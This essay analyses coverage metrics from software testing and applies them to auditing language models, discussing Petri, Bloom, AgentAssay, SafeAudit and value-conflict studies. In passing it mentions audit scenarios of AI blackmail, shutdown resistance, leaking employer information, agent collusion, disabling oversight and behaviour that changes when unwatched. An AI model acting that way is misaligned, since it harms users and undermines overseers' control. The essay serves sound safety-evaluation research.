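The stricter the criterion, the larger this error can be. On NASA software for docking a space shuttle, the highest possible score was 97.94% for decision coverage but 50.86% for the strictest criterion in the study. A team that scored 50% on that criterion would have covered almost everything it could.

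The denominator also depends on how a programmer writes the code. Splitting one complicated condition into several simple ones leaves the program's behavior unchanged, but it can greatly change how many tests a coverage criterion requires.

A team can still compare two test suites for the same program, because both scores have the same denominator and correcting it would not change which suite scores higher. An error in the denominator matters when the team sets a fixed target or compares percentages from different programs.

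### Bugs found after coverage levels off

Running a faulty line again adds no statement coverage, but a later run may be the one that triggers the bug. In the OpenSSL example, triggering the bug took up to 20 hours. When Hazimeh and colleagues extended their campaigns from one day to seven, a fuzzer called MOPT-AFL triggered 11 more bugs. Honggfuzz, which had been faster on the first day, triggered none of those 11. Hazimeh and colleagues do not report branch coverage for these campaigns, so some of the 11 may have been in newly covered code.

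Groce and colleagues tested two versions of SpiderMonkey, Mozilla's JavaScript engine, with a tool that generates random JavaScript programs. For each version, they made 192 test suites, each from 30 minutes of testing. On the older version, every suite covered between about 13,700 and 14,050 branches, a difference of less than 3%. The number of faults each suite found varied widely, and its correlation with branch coverage was 0.31.

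Half of the suites came from the ordinary tool and half from a modified one that varies its probabilities from test to test. The modified tool tends to improve both coverage and fault detection. When Groce and colleagues looked at each half separately, the correlation on the older version disappeared for both tools. On the newer version, it disappeared for the modified tool but was still 0.29 for the ordinary one.

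They argue that this result weakens the case for coverage less than it seems to. Testers rarely need to choose between two suites from the same random tool, which differ only by chance, but they do need to choose between tools. In this experiment, the better tool also had higher coverage. On this view, coverage is useful for comparing testing methods even if it can't rank suites from the same method.

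When coverage stops rising, it therefore makes more sense to change the starting inputs or try another tool than to stop testing. Groce and colleagues note that some teams instead stop when the number of bugs found per dollar has clearly fallen. That rule offers little help to a team whose tests have found no bugs.

### Generating tests to raise coverage

A tool can generate tests specifically to increase coverage, and Gay and colleagues studied whether such tests are good. They used seven systems: four from the avionics company Rockwell Collins, the NASA docking software, and two parts of the infusion pump. For each unit of coverage, they used the model checker to try to prove that no input could cover it. When the proof failed, the model checker produced an input that covered the unit, and they used that input as a test.

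They compared four criteria, three of which appear in the table below. Decision coverage requires each true-or-false decision to come out both ways. Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), the criterion used in aviation, also requires tests to show that each condition within a decision can change the outcome by itself. Observable MC/DC further requires that the condition's effect can reach an output.

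The model checker produced many redundant tests, so Gay and colleagues reduced each collection to 50 small suites per criterion without losing coverage. They paired each of these with a random suite of the same size and ran both on up to 250 mutants per system. The table gives the median percentage of mutants detected by tests that check only the system's outputs. Each cell lists the generated suites' figure first, then the random suites' figure.

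| System | Decision | MC/DC | Observable MC/DC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight guidance, lateral | 34.2 / 57.6 | 79.8 / 93.4 | 95.3 / 90.1 |
| Flight guidance, vertical | 31.0 / 41.1 | 59.3 / 78.2 | 97.5 / 77.4 |
| Cockpit display, part 1 | 13.1 / 32.2 | 18.6 / 36.0 | 90.5 / 83.5 |
| Cockpit display, part 2 | 48.1 / 70.8 | 79.8 / 86.0 | 95.7 / 88.9 |
| Shuttle docking | 20.1 / 2.0 | 23.3 / 2.0 | 26.9 / 2.0 |
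| Infusion pump, dosing | 25.5 / 8.9 | 31.6 / 11.3 | 43.3 / 12.1 |
| Infusion pump, alarms | 35.7 / 14.6 | 40.5 / 14.6 | 58.3 / 15.4 |

On the four Rockwell Collins systems, test suites generated for decision coverage or MC/DC did worse than random suites of the same size. On the first part of the cockpit display, the MC/DC suites reached 100% coverage but detected only 18.6% of the mutants. The same suites detected 88.6% when Gay and colleagues gave them an oracle that checked every internal variable as well as the outputs. The tests ran the faulty code, which corrupted the program's state, but the errors rarely reached an output.

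Much of this comes from how the tests were generated. The model checker looks for any input that covers the unit, so its tests tend to last only a step or two and leave most inputs at zero or false. If a later line computes `x and y` and `y` is false, an error in `x` doesn't change the result. The random tests lasted up to ten steps and varied every input, so errors had more chances to affect the result.

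In the other three systems, by contrast, much of the code runs only under very specific conditions, which random tests rarely meet. On the docking software, random tests met less than half of the MC/DC requirements and detected 2% of the mutants. A tool that aims for coverage does much better on these systems, but even its best suites missed most of the docking software's mutants.

Observable MC/DC beat random testing on all seven systems because it also covers the step from a wrong value to a wrong output. But generating tests for it takes a lot of work, and its advantage did not fully carry over to the infusion pump's real faults, for which Gay and colleagues measured the percentage of tests that failed. On the dosing software, 40.4% of the Observable MC/DC tests failed, against 30.3% of the random ones. Ordinary MC/DC did much worse than random testing there, with 1.8% of its tests failing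 against 27.3% of the random tests it was compared with. On the alarm software, random tests did much better than Observable MC/DC, mainly because almost all the random tests triggered the same easy fault. The percentage of failing tests doesn't show how many faults were found, so these results are weaker evidence than the ones for mutants.

Coverage worked better when Gay and colleagues used it as a filter, starting from 1,000 random tests and keeping only those that added coverage. On the vertical flight guidance system, suites filtered by MC/DC detected 81.9% of the mutants, compared with 76.6% for unfiltered random suites of the same size. The gains were smaller on the other Rockwell Collins systems, and filtering made little difference on the three systems where the random tests covered too little. Chen and colleagues likewise found that coverage helps to pick good tests from an existing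 collection.

A coverage criterion specifies what to cover but not how. Gay notes in *To Call, or Not to Call* that a tool can cover a branch by calling the method that contains it, either directly or through another method. Automated tools tend to call methods indirectly because this covers more code quickly, so their tests can be very different from a human tester's even when both meet the same target. When employers require a certain level of coverage, Groce and colleagues advise testers to write good tests that also reach that level, instead of aiming at the number.

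### Using coverage to find gaps

The objections so far concern code that tests have run. Tests can't find faults in code they don't run, so a list of uncovered lines is more useful than a coverage percentage. The list also doesn't depend on the total number of lines counted, though some lines on it may be unreachable.

An unreachable line can be a sign of a bug. In 2014, a serious flaw became public in the code that Apple's iOS used to set up encrypted connections. The instruction `goto fail` appeared twice in a row. The first belonged to an `if` statement and ran only after an error, but the second always ran and skipped the rest of the function, including the check that the server held the key it claimed to have. The function then reported success.

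No test could have run the skipped check, so a coverage report would have listed it as uncovered. Groce and colleagues think this should have alarmed anyone able to test the code properly, but they doubt it would have in practice. Few teams require tests to run every statement, and a tester might have assumed the check was just hard to test. A compiler warning about unreachable code might have caught the mistake just as well.

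They add that even this cautious use of coverage rests on an assumption, because nobody knew how often covering the code would have led testers to the bugs they missed. The later study of SAP HANA found more bugs in uncovered code than in covered code, which supports the assumption for one large program. A tester who fills a gap also has to check what the newly covered code does. Otherwise the code drops off the list of gaps with any bugs in it still hidden.

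## Coverage of topics, scenarios and their combinations

The simplest form of behavioral coverage starts with a list of situations and reports the share that the auditor has presented to the target. The auditor has to write this list before looking for situations that no conversation has explored, whereas a tester looking for code that no test has run can start from the source, which contains every line.

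How much that share means depends on the list. An auditor could take the list from a taxonomy of harms, the developer's rules for the model, or records of how people use the model.

### Where the list can come from

A harm taxonomy lists the kinds of damage a model could do or help with. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) sorts test scenarios into eight sensitive topics, including biological safety, cybersecurity, politics and mental illness. Many of the topics come from AI companies' usage policies. A list can also name types of misconduct. *Petri Bloom*, a tool from Meridian Labs for generating audit scenarios, comes with more than 20 types, such as blackmail, flattery and resistance to shutdown.

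Lists like these are short, so an auditor can complete them too easily. An auditor can check off blackmail after testing one scenario, but a model might threaten only an engineer who plans to replace it. The taxonomy lists harms without the circumstances that lead to them, and it omits any harm its writers didn't think of.

Petri's scoring dimensions would be an even worse list for measuring coverage. Meridian Labs provides 38, and by default the judge scores every transcript on all of them, so a single conversation would give 100% coverage.

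The developer's rules are a more detailed source. Some developers publish a behavior specification, a document that sets out how their models should act, and an auditor can count the clauses that at least one scenario tests. This is the same idea as checking that each requirement for an infusion pump has a test. An advantage is that the auditor doesn't choose the denominator.

A specification covers only the cases its writers foresaw. Testing its clauses one at a time also misses conflicts between them, a criticism Zhang and colleagues make of SpecEval, an earlier tool that audits models against individual principles. It can also be unclear whether a response breaks a clause. When three models judged the same responses against OpenAI's specification, each pair of judges agreed on only 68% to 77% of them.

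Records of real use avoid some of this guesswork. *Clio* (2024) describes a system that groups conversations with Anthropic's Claude models by topic, without showing analysts the conversations. It can find thousands of clusters in a dataset and arranges them in a hierarchy, with broad categories such as writing assistance containing narrower ones such as help with a dark comedy. An auditor could count the clusters in which the target has had at least one test conversation.

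Because the size of each cluster is known, the auditor can also weight it by frequency:

```
weighted coverage = conversations in tested clusters / conversations in all clusters
```

Suppose a model has 1,000 clusters of use, and the 50 largest contain 60% of the conversations. An audit that tests only those 50 covers 5% of the clusters and 60% of the conversations. The share of conversations is more useful for estimating what a typical user will encounter, but it can mislead an auditor looking for the worst behavior. If one use accounts for 0.1% of conversations but misconduct there would do 1,000 times as much damage as elsewhere, that use carries about as much expected harm as all the others together, assuming the model misbehaves at the same rate in every use.

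Clio is also likely to leave out some of these rare uses. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which studies attacks on Clio's privacy protections, explains that Clio removes clusters with few conversations (fewer than 50, for example) or few users. It does this to protect people whose conversations might identify them. Records of past use also can't include deployments that haven't started yet, such as the first time a company lets a model manage its servers alone.

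Some useful scenarios would probably match no entry on any of these lists. In one seed that Anthropic published with Petri, the auditor has to get the target to misbehave by sending it only up and down arrows. Someone who wrote seeds only to fill gaps in a list would be unlikely to think of this one.

### Covering combinations of circumstances

A more detailed list describes each scenario by several factors, such as who the user is, how much is at stake and whether anyone seems to be watching. Testing each value at least once is easy, but a model may misbehave only when several values occur together. Combinatorial coverage measures how many combinations of values the tests include.

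Take three factors with two values each. The target is either watched or unwatched, has either plenty of time or a deadline, and works either as an assistant or as an autonomous agent. There are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible scenarios, and an auditor runs four of them:

| Scenario | Oversight | Time | Role |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | watched | plenty | assistant |
| 2 | watched | deadline | agent |
| 3 | unwatched | plenty | agent |
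| 4 | unwatched | deadline | assistant |

The four scenarios cover all 12 pairs of values from different factors. For example, row 3 pairs "agent" with "unwatched", and row 2 pairs "agent" with "deadline". But the auditor has never tested all three values together, as an unwatched agent with a deadline, because the scenarios only need to cover pairs.

In general, t-way coverage is the share of all combinations of t values, each from a different factor, that appear in at least one test:

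```
t-way coverage = t-way combinations in the tests / all possible t-way combinations
```

The savings grow quickly with the number of factors. Ten factors with four values each give 4^10 = 1,048,576 scenarios. But there are only 45 ways to choose two of the ten factors, each with 4 × 4 = 16 pairs of values, which makes 720 pairs. Every scenario has one value for each factor and so covers 45 pairs, which means that covering all 720 takes at least 720/45 = 16 scenarios. The true minimum is a little higher, because with ten factors some pairs have to repeat, but a few dozen well-chosen scenarios are enough.

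Even random scenarios cover pairs quickly. A random scenario includes a given combination of t values with probability 1/4^t, so n random scenarios cover on average 1 − (1 − 1/4^t)^n of all such combinations. The last column of the table shows this share for 111 scenarios, the size of Petri's original seed library.

| Values combined | Possible combinations | Covered by one scenario | Lower limit on scenarios needed | Covered by 111 random scenarios |
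|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 10 | 4 | 100% |
| 2 | 720 | 45 | 16 | 99.9% |
| 3 | 7,680 | 120 | 64 | 82.6% |
| 4 | 53,760 | 210 | 256 | 35.2% |
| 6 | 860,160 | 210 | 4,096 | 2.7% |
| 10 | 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 0.01% |

The same 111 conversations could therefore support a claim of 99.9% coverage or of 0.01%. An auditor who reports combinatorial coverage has to say how many values each combination contains, and needs a reason to think that larger combinations rarely matter.

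Some combinations are also impossible, such as a target without tools that deletes files. The auditor should remove these from the denominator, as a tester would like to do with dead code. Impossible combinations are often easier to identify than dead code, since a person can usually recognize one by reading it.

### How many factors it takes to cause a failure

For ordinary software, there is evidence that small combinations of conditions cause most failures. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) examined failure reports and counted how many conditions had to hold at once for the failure to occur. *Combinatorial Coverage Measurement* (Kuhn, 2012) gives the example of a device that failed when its altitude setting was 0 meters and its flow volume was below 2.2 liters per minute. That failure involves two factors, so tests that cover all pairs of values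 would trigger it.

According to NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, one or two factors caused most failures, and beyond two, the number of failures fell with each additional factor. NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* compares six studies of software from medical devices, a web browser and a NASA database, among others. The largest number of factors in any failure ranged from four to six across the studies. One study used faults that researchers had planted, and NIST calls the data "certainly not conclusive". NIST's later summary, *Our Research Program*, reports that no failure involving more than six factors had been found in thousands of failure reports.

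Testing every pair of values is not enough to find all faults. LogiGear Magazine's *Combinatorial Software Testing* cites estimates that it would find from 50% to 97% of them. The article also describes a medical device failure that required four conditions, including that the patient had received an extra dose on demand and that 31 days had passed. NIST advises covering all combinations of four to six values, which it calls "effectively exhaustive" testing.

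In the example with ten factors, covering all combinations of six values would take at least 4,096 scenarios. That is more than 20 times the size of Petri's full default audit, which typically takes a few hours. A large developer could afford this, so the main question is whether NIST's limit of six applies to language models.

There are good reasons to doubt that language model failures also involve few factors. In code, the altitude fault corresponds to a condition such as `altitude_adj == 0 && volume < 2.2`, and programmers seldom join many conditions in one decision, which may be why software failures involve so few factors. A language model's answer depends on the whole conversation rather than on conditions that someone wrote, so many weak influences could add up.

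Suppose one of the four values of each factor puts some pressure on the target, and the target misbehaves only when at least seven of the ten factors have that value. About 0.35% of random scenarios meet this condition, so a set of 111 has only a 32% chance of including one that does, even though it covers 99.9% of all pairs of values. Real models may well be simpler than this hypothetical target, but nothing in the way they work rules it out.

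Researchers could estimate the number for models as NIST did for software, by starting from known failures and working out which combinations of conditions produce them. Anthropic did something like this on a small scale with Petri. After seeing models leak evidence of a fictional employer's wrongdoing, its researchers changed features of the scenario to see which ones mattered. Leaks depended substantially on whether the model was acting autonomously, whether the company's leaders were involved and whether there was any real wrongdoing. Hints that made the story more dramatic had a measurable effect on only two of the models.

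At least three factors therefore influence how often the target leaks, in scenarios that also give it the tools to contact outsiders. These factors don't fully determine whether it leaks. Some models still sometimes reported a company for dumping clean water into the ocean, even though the documents described the dumping as harmless.

This makes a single test of each combination much weaker evidence than in most software testing. If a target misbehaves in 10% of conversations under some combination, one conversation misses the problem 90% of the time, and an auditor needs 29 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal et al., 2025) ran the same scenarios five times each. Results were fairly stable for scenarios that almost always or almost never produced the behavior, but for those in between, small differences in the conversation could change the result. An auditor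 would do better to report how many times the target has faced each combination than to check it off after one try.

Choosing the factors is also a problem. A medical device has a fixed set of settings that the tester can read from the manual, but no such list exists for the features of a conversation that affect a language model. If a failure depends on the user's spelling and the auditor's ten factors don't include spelling, covering every combination of those factors could still miss it.

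### Scenario coverage for automated vehicles

Engineers who test automated vehicles face a similar problem. To limit it, the manufacturer first defines an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which the vehicle is supposed to drive itself. The domain might include motorways in daylight at up to 100 km/h and exclude snow. The engineers then list events that can happen within the domain, such as another car cutting in, and describe each by a few quantities, such as the distance to the other car and the difference in speed. Scenario coverage is the share of these events and ranges of values that the tests include.

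Most of these quantities are continuous, so the engineers have to divide them into intervals, and a wide interval can hide a dangerous case. Suppose the test vehicle is closing on the other car at 10 meters per second, and one interval contains all distances from 10 to 20 meters. At 19 meters the vehicle has 1.9 seconds to react, and at 11 meters only 1.1. It may brake in time from 19 meters and crash from 11, but a test at either distance would cover the interval. Narrower intervals reduce this problem but multiply the number of combinations.

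It is also hard to know whether the list of events is complete. A vehicle could pass every test involving cars, cyclists and pedestrians and then encounter a loose mattress on the road, which was not on the list. Driving data can show how often each listed event happens, but even a very large dataset may not include the rarest events.

Audits of language models face both difficulties, usually without the limited domain that makes the vehicle problem manageable. A vehicle can be designed to stop driving itself when it starts to snow, but a general-purpose chatbot has to respond to whatever its users type. The method should therefore suit narrow products better. A company that deploys a model only to book travel could list the kinds of request, customer and tool involved, and treat anything else as outside the domain. It would still have to test whether the model recognizes when a conversation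 has left the domain.

### What Petri and Bloom record

Petri's seed library is the closest thing its users have to a shared list of situations. It began with 111 seeds in October 2025, and Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added 70, for a total of 181. The new seeds include scenarios about collusion between several AI agents, conflicts between professional duty and ethics, and private information that could clear someone of an accusation. Meridian Labs' current version has more than 170 seeds.

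Petri doesn't report a coverage figure, and its seed library would make a poor denominator for one. An auditor who ran all 111 original seeds would have covered the whole library in 2025 but only 61% of it after the update, even though the audit hadn't changed. Users can select seeds by tag, such as those about sycophancy, but a count of tags, like a count of seeds, would measure coverage only of what the library's writers had thought of.

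The writers also choose seeds to get informative results rather than to maximize coverage. Anthropic describes brainstorming widely, drawing on real incidents and other safety research, then dropping ideas that seem redundant or unlikely to produce an informative result. It suggests trying drafts on older models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which misbehave more readily. This is a sensible way to collect productive tests, but it favors situations where older models already fail. Anthropic calls the mix of seeds "largely arbitrary" and warns that the absolute scores depend on it.

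Generating more seeds automatically does not necessarily widen the range of scenarios tested. Anthropic found, when it released Petri, that models were good at turning one seed into many variants but poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch. Newer models may be better at this. If they aren't, an auditor could turn 111 seeds into 10,000 and still explore little more than the original 111 ideas.

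Counting seeds also assumes that the target faces the situation the seed describes. In early tests of leaks, the auditor sometimes presented the target as an assistant that reports to a user, when the researchers wanted an autonomous agent. The changes that made Petri 2.0 more realistic hid the opportunities for misconduct among ordinary material later in the conversation, and some targets never noticed them. A seed count would include those runs even though the target never had to make the choice the seed was about. Coverage should therefore be measured from the transcripts, by checking what the target saw and responded to.

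Gupta and colleagues introduced Bloom as a companion to Petri, which is meant for discovering unexpected behaviors. Bloom is meant to measure how often a single known behavior occurs, and it starts from a description of that behavior. A model analyzes the description, generates scenarios that might produce the behavior, and writes the situation, the user and the target's system message for each. Other models then run the conversations and score them.

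Bloom has a diversity setting that determines how many of the scenarios are new ideas. With 50 scenarios and a diversity of 0.2, the model invents 0.2 × 50 = 10 scenarios and makes four altered versions of each. Bloom also has a model rate the variety of the whole set from 1 to 10. Neither number measures coverage, because neither is based on a comparison with a list of possible scenarios. Ten distinct scenarios might include most of the ways a narrow behavior can arise, or a tiny share of them.

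Meridian Labs' version of Bloom replaces the random alterations with named variations, such as adding emotional pressure or changing a minor detail. Five base scenarios with two variations each give 15 tests. Each test applies at most one variation, so for any two variations, the tests include neither, only the first and only the second, but never both. Pairwise coverage is therefore 75%, however many variations the user adds. A few tests that combine variations would cover the missing pairs.

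Gupta and colleagues came closer to measuring coverage when they had Bloom write 100 questions to test a model for political bias. They sorted the questions by topic, ideological slant and type (requests for opinions, questions about policy and questions about culture). The topics were fairly evenly spread, but almost none of the questions were about culture, whichever model wrote them and whatever settings the researchers tried. Sorting the questions into only three types revealed a gap that would be easy to miss when reading 100 varied questions.

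The choice of model affected the other categories. Claude Opus 4.1 and Grok 4 mostly wrote requests for opinions, while GPT-5 and Kimi K2 mostly wrote questions about policy. GPT-5's questions were nearly all politically neutral, and Grok 4 wrote more questions with a Democratic slant than any other model. An auditor can therefore fill some gaps by using several models to write scenarios. Similarly, fuzzing found more crashes with several kinds of feedback than with one. But no mix of these models would have supplied the missing questions about culture, so an auditor would have had to request them.

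### Scenarios built from pairs of values

The study by Zhang and colleagues resembles a very large pairwise test. They began with 3,307 values, such as diplomatic cooperation and national sovereignty, that other researchers had identified in real conversations with Claude. They drew 150,000 random pairs and had models write a request for each pair that would make the two values conflict. In one example, a user asks for a paragraph, without any caveats, telling the company's board that moving to cloud computing will definitely halve its IT costs. The target has to choose between following the instruction and serving the company's interests.

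The 3,307 values form 3,307 × 3,306 / 2 = 5,466,471 possible pairs, and the sample covered about 2.7% of them. Each value appeared in about 91 pairs on average, so coverage of individual values was practically complete. As with the ten factors above, the coverage figure depends almost entirely on the size of the combinations.

For each request, Zhang and colleagues also wrote two versions in which the user clearly favored one of the values. After they removed refusals and incomplete results, more than 410,000 scenarios remained. Many were similar, so they used a model to map each scenario to a point, with similar texts close together, and selected scenarios whose points were far enough apart. About 300,000 passed a loose version of this test, and at least 150,000 of those differed in topic or in the opinion the user expressed.

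They then gave the scenarios to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. For each of the two values in a scenario, another model scored every answer from 0 (strongly against the value) to 6 (strongly for it). They measured disagreement by calculating the standard deviation of the 12 scores for each value and taking the larger of the two. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of the 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000.

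Disagreement between models was a useful sign of problems in the rules themselves. Zhang and colleagues had three judges check, by majority vote, whether the answers of five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's specification. The judges flagged all five answers as violations or unclear cases in 1.1% of a random sample of scenarios, and in 5.1% of the scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed strongly. The rate ranged from 0.7% in the scenarios with the least disagreement to 9.7% in those with the most.

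Some of these cases were direct conflicts between clauses. Under the specification, a model should assume that users mean well, and also avoid giving help that could be dangerous. When a user requests risky information for a plausible research purpose, both helping and refusing can violate a clause. Testing one clause at a time might never produce this conflict, which is the best argument for covering pairs.

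The results don't show how much the pairing contributed, because all the scenarios in these comparisons came from pairs. A test of pairwise coverage would compare how many distinct problems these scenarios revealed with how many an equal number of scenarios built from single values revealed. The three judges also agreed only moderately, so some flagged answers may reflect unclear wording rather than bad behavior.

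Sensitive topics lost more scenarios than others because the models that wrote the requests often refused to write about them. Zhang and colleagues report that this left too few scenarios about serious biological and chemical risks. Three requests for each of 150,000 pairs would have made 450,000, so refusals and failures removed up to 9% of the total. Much of what was missing was in the areas where a harm taxonomy would call for the most testing, which an overall figure of 91% would not show. An auditor who uses models to write scenarios should therefore report coverage separately for each topic, and report how many requests the writing models refused.

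## Coverage of the target's actions, and searches that reward novelty

Scenario coverage counts the situations an auditor sets up, whereas code coverage counts what a program does with its input. The closest counterpart to code coverage in an audit is therefore a count of the tools the target called, the order it called them in, and the states it reached. Many targets now act through tools, such as functions that read files or send email. Each call leaves an entry in the transcript, and a script can count these entries without a judge.

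### Tools, paths and states

*AgentAssay* (Bhardwaj, 2026) proposes five kinds of coverage for AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1. The software of the same name checks whether an agent has got worse after a change to its instructions, tools or model.

| Coverage | Formula |
|---|---|
| Tool | tools called / tools available |
| Path | distinct paths seen / estimated number of paths |
| State | 1 − e^(−s/λ), where s is the number of distinct states seen |
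| Boundary | extreme parameter values tried / all extreme parameter values |
| Model | language models tested / models the agent is meant to run on |

An agent with ten tools has a tool coverage of 0.3 if the tests make it call three of them. Bhardwaj notes that a single trivial call counts as much as many varied ones. Another problem in audits is that a well-behaved target should never call some tools. If the clinical assistant in the earlier example had a tool for disabling its own oversight, tool coverage could reach 1.0 only if the target misbehaved. It would make more sense to count only the tools that the target had an opportunity and a reason to use. In Petri, the auditor also makes up the tools, so it could raise tool coverage by declaring fewer.

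A path is the sequence of actions and tool calls in one run, ignoring the text. Nobody can list every path an agent might take, so AgentAssay estimates the number with Chao1, a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species live in an area from the ones they have seen:

```
estimated paths = d + f1² / (2 × f2)
```

Here d is the number of distinct paths seen, f1 is the number that appeared exactly once, and f2 is the number that appeared exactly twice. If many paths have appeared only once, there are probably many more that haven't appeared yet.

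Suppose 30 conversations follow 12 distinct paths, six of them once each, three twice each and three six times each. The estimated total is 12 + 36/6 = 18 paths, so path coverage is 12/18, or 67%. If the next conversation follows a new path, the estimate rises to 13 + 49/6, or about 21, and coverage falls to 61%. The drop is reasonable because a new path suggests that others remain, but it means an auditor can lower the score by finding a new path.

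Bhardwaj also argues that path coverage approaches 100% as testing continues. This is a weakness in an audit, because even narrow tests would approach 100%. An auditor who ran one seed instruction ten thousand times could get close, since Chao1 estimates only how many paths that seed would eventually produce.

State coverage has no real denominator. A state combines the agent's place in its workflow, its stored variables and its recent conversation, so the number of possible states is infinite. Someone first has to decide which states to treat as the same, and then set λ to the number of distinct states they expect from that kind of agent. An audit that reaches 50 states scores only 63% if λ is 50, even though that is the expected number, and 22% if λ is 200. Bhardwaj acknowledges a chicken-and-egg problem, because estimating λ takes test runs. The score can compare two audits that use the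 same λ, but it isn't the percentage of the agent's possible states that an audit reached.

### Combining the five figures

AgentAssay's overall score is the geometric mean of the five:

```
overall = (tool × path × state × boundary × model)^(1/5)
```

Suppose an audit scores 0.9 on four kinds of coverage but only 0.1 on boundary coverage, because the target never made a payment of zero or the maximum amount. The ordinary average is 0.74, but the geometric mean is (0.9⁴ × 0.1)^(1/5), or 0.58. If the audit had tried no extreme values at all, the geometric mean would be zero.

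This makes a gap harder to hide, but it makes the total hard to interpret. Doubling any one of the five figures multiplies the total by 2^(1/5), or about 1.15, so trying 2% of the extreme values instead of 1% raises the total as much as calling all of the tools instead of half. In an audit of a single model, model coverage is always 1, which raises the total however little the audit covers. An auditor could avoid both problems by reporting the figures separately.

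AgentAssay can also find the kind of coverage that is furthest below its goal and generate a test to raise it, for example one that should lead the agent to call an unused tool.

Bhardwaj claims that, under "mild regularity conditions", a set of tests with at least as much coverage as another on all five measures will detect at least as many faults on average. The paper does not prove this or specify the conditions. Taken literally, the claim implies that any two sets with equal coverage detect equally many faults on average, even if one calls each tool once and the other calls each a hundred times in different ways.

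The experiments, which included 7,605 trials with five models on three kinds of task, don't support the claim either. The part that Bhardwaj cites as the test of the claim reports token counts, costs and response times, but no coverage scores or faults. In the main comparison, every model passed every trial, so there were no failures for coverage to predict. The software detected changes in behavior in 86% of cases, but it used a separate statistical summary of each run to do so. Bhardwaj writes that experiments with deliberately introduced faults are in preparation.

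Anyone with old audits could test the claim with fairly little compute, because AgentAssay can calculate coverage from stored transcripts without running the agent again.

### Looking for what a benchmark misses

Researchers can look for unsafe actions that an existing set of tests misses, instead of listing everything a target could do. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) does this for agent safety benchmarks. (This is a different Chen from the one who studied test suites.) Its tool, SafeAudit, uses a language model to write new tests in two stages.

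In the first stage, the model receives a list of the target's tools. It writes chains of three to five calls that a real user might trigger, and identifies the step where each chain could go wrong. In one example, a user asks the target to forward the third-quarter financial results to the billing head. The target searches the email, searches the contacts and sends the message. But the contact search returns two billing heads, one of whom is an outside contractor, and a target that picks the first contact without asking could leak the financial results.

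In the second stage, the model turns each chain into a specific request. It varies the user's job and circumstances and how much the user lets the target decide. Most of these users mean no harm, and the danger comes from how the target handles the task.

SafeAudit then measures how many of the new tests the benchmark fails to cover:

1. For each test in the benchmark, a language model writes a rule, starting with MUST or MUST NOT, that would prevent the unsafe behavior.
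2. The researchers reduce these to a small set of rules, usually between 7 and 20, that makes the target safe on the benchmark's own tests.
3. They run the target on the new tests, adding the rules to its system message one after another. Once a rule makes the target act safely on a test, they set that test aside.
4. The share of new tests on which the target still acts unsafely after the last rule is the uncovered rate.

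This treats two failures as the same if the same rule prevents both, however different their transcripts are. That is a sensible way to decide which differences matter, because it groups failures by what would fix them.

Chen and Yan's team tested SafeAudit on three benchmarks with four environments each, such as email or online shopping, and wrote 500 tests per environment. They compared it with two other ways of writing tests. DirectGen prompts a model directly for unsafe behaviors, and SIRAJ works through a fixed list of risk categories. The table gives average uncovered rates over the 12 environments.

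| Target | DirectGen | SIRAJ | SafeAudit |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 22.8% | 30.0% | 45.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 9.2% | 19.4% | 29.9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 7.7% | 17.0% | 19.0% |

SafeAudit had the highest rate in 31 of the 36 combinations of target and environment. According to the paper's summary, the benchmarks miss more than 20% of unsafe behavior, but on AgentHarm, one of the three benchmarks, SafeAudit's rate was below 20% for every target and environment.

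These results show that a target can follow all the rules derived from a benchmark and still act unsafely in the same environment with the same tools. They don't measure how complete the benchmarks are, because the uncovered rate is a percentage of the tests that SafeAudit generated. An uncovered rate of 45% doesn't mean that a benchmark covers 55% of all unsafe behavior.

The rate also depends heavily on the target. On the same tests in one benchmark's health environment, it was 69.6% for GPT-4o-mini and 13.4% for GPT-5. If a target never acted unsafely, the rate would be 0%, and even a very narrow benchmark would look complete. The policy coverage in *PROBE* has the opposite flaw, since it would be 0% for such a target.

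The comparison between SafeAudit and DirectGen isn't entirely fair. SafeAudit instructs the model to discard any failure that a simple rule would block, which is almost exactly what the uncovered rate measures. DirectGen has no similar instruction, so some of SafeAudit's lead may come from that instruction rather than from working through chains of tool calls.

SafeAudit's lead over DirectGen also depended on the judge. In the email environment, it was 24.6 percentage points with the usual judge but only 12.2 with GPT-4.1. Reordering the rules changed the rate too, with a standard deviation of about 5 to 9 points.

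As the number of tests rose from 10 to 100, the uncovered rate increased and then leveled off. Chen and colleagues interpret this as a gradual approach to broader coverage. But the rate is a proportion of the tests, so if 56% of the tests that SafeAudit writes get past the rules, it will settle near 56% even if the tests are all alike. A count of distinct failures would show whether further tests still found new ones.

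Another of their analyses comes closer to such a count. They sorted the cases by how the fault arises (five types, such as ambiguity or outdated information), where in the task it arises (four stages), and what distinguishes the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of the unsafe cases that SafeAudit left uncovered had a combination of these three features absent from the benchmark.

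The five types and four stages make 20 combinations, which an audit could use as its units of coverage. An auditor should count the combinations in which the target had a chance to fail, whether or not it did.

### Scoring variety without a list

When there is no list of units, an auditor can measure how much the transcripts differ from one another. The auditor usually starts with an embedding, which places similar texts close together, as in the study of conflicting values, and then calculates a similarity for each pair of transcripts, from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical).

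The simplest score is the mean embedding distance, which is the average of 1 minus the similarity over all pairs of transcripts. It can be misleading when the transcripts fall into a few groups. Suppose an auditor repeats two unrelated conversations 50 times each, producing 100 transcripts. Of the 4,950 pairs, 2,500 have a distance of 1 and the rest have a distance of 0, so the mean is 0.505. In a second audit, all 100 conversations are different and every pair has a similarity of 0.5, so the mean is 0.5, slightly lower than in the first audit even though the conversations are more varied.

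The Vendi score handles this case much better. Friedman and Dieng introduced it in *The Vendi Score* (2022), borrowing from ecologists, who describe the diversity of a habitat as an effective number of species. Put the similarities of n transcripts in an n × n table K, with 1s on the diagonal, and divide every entry by n. The score is then

```
Vendi = exp( −Σ λi × ln λi )
```

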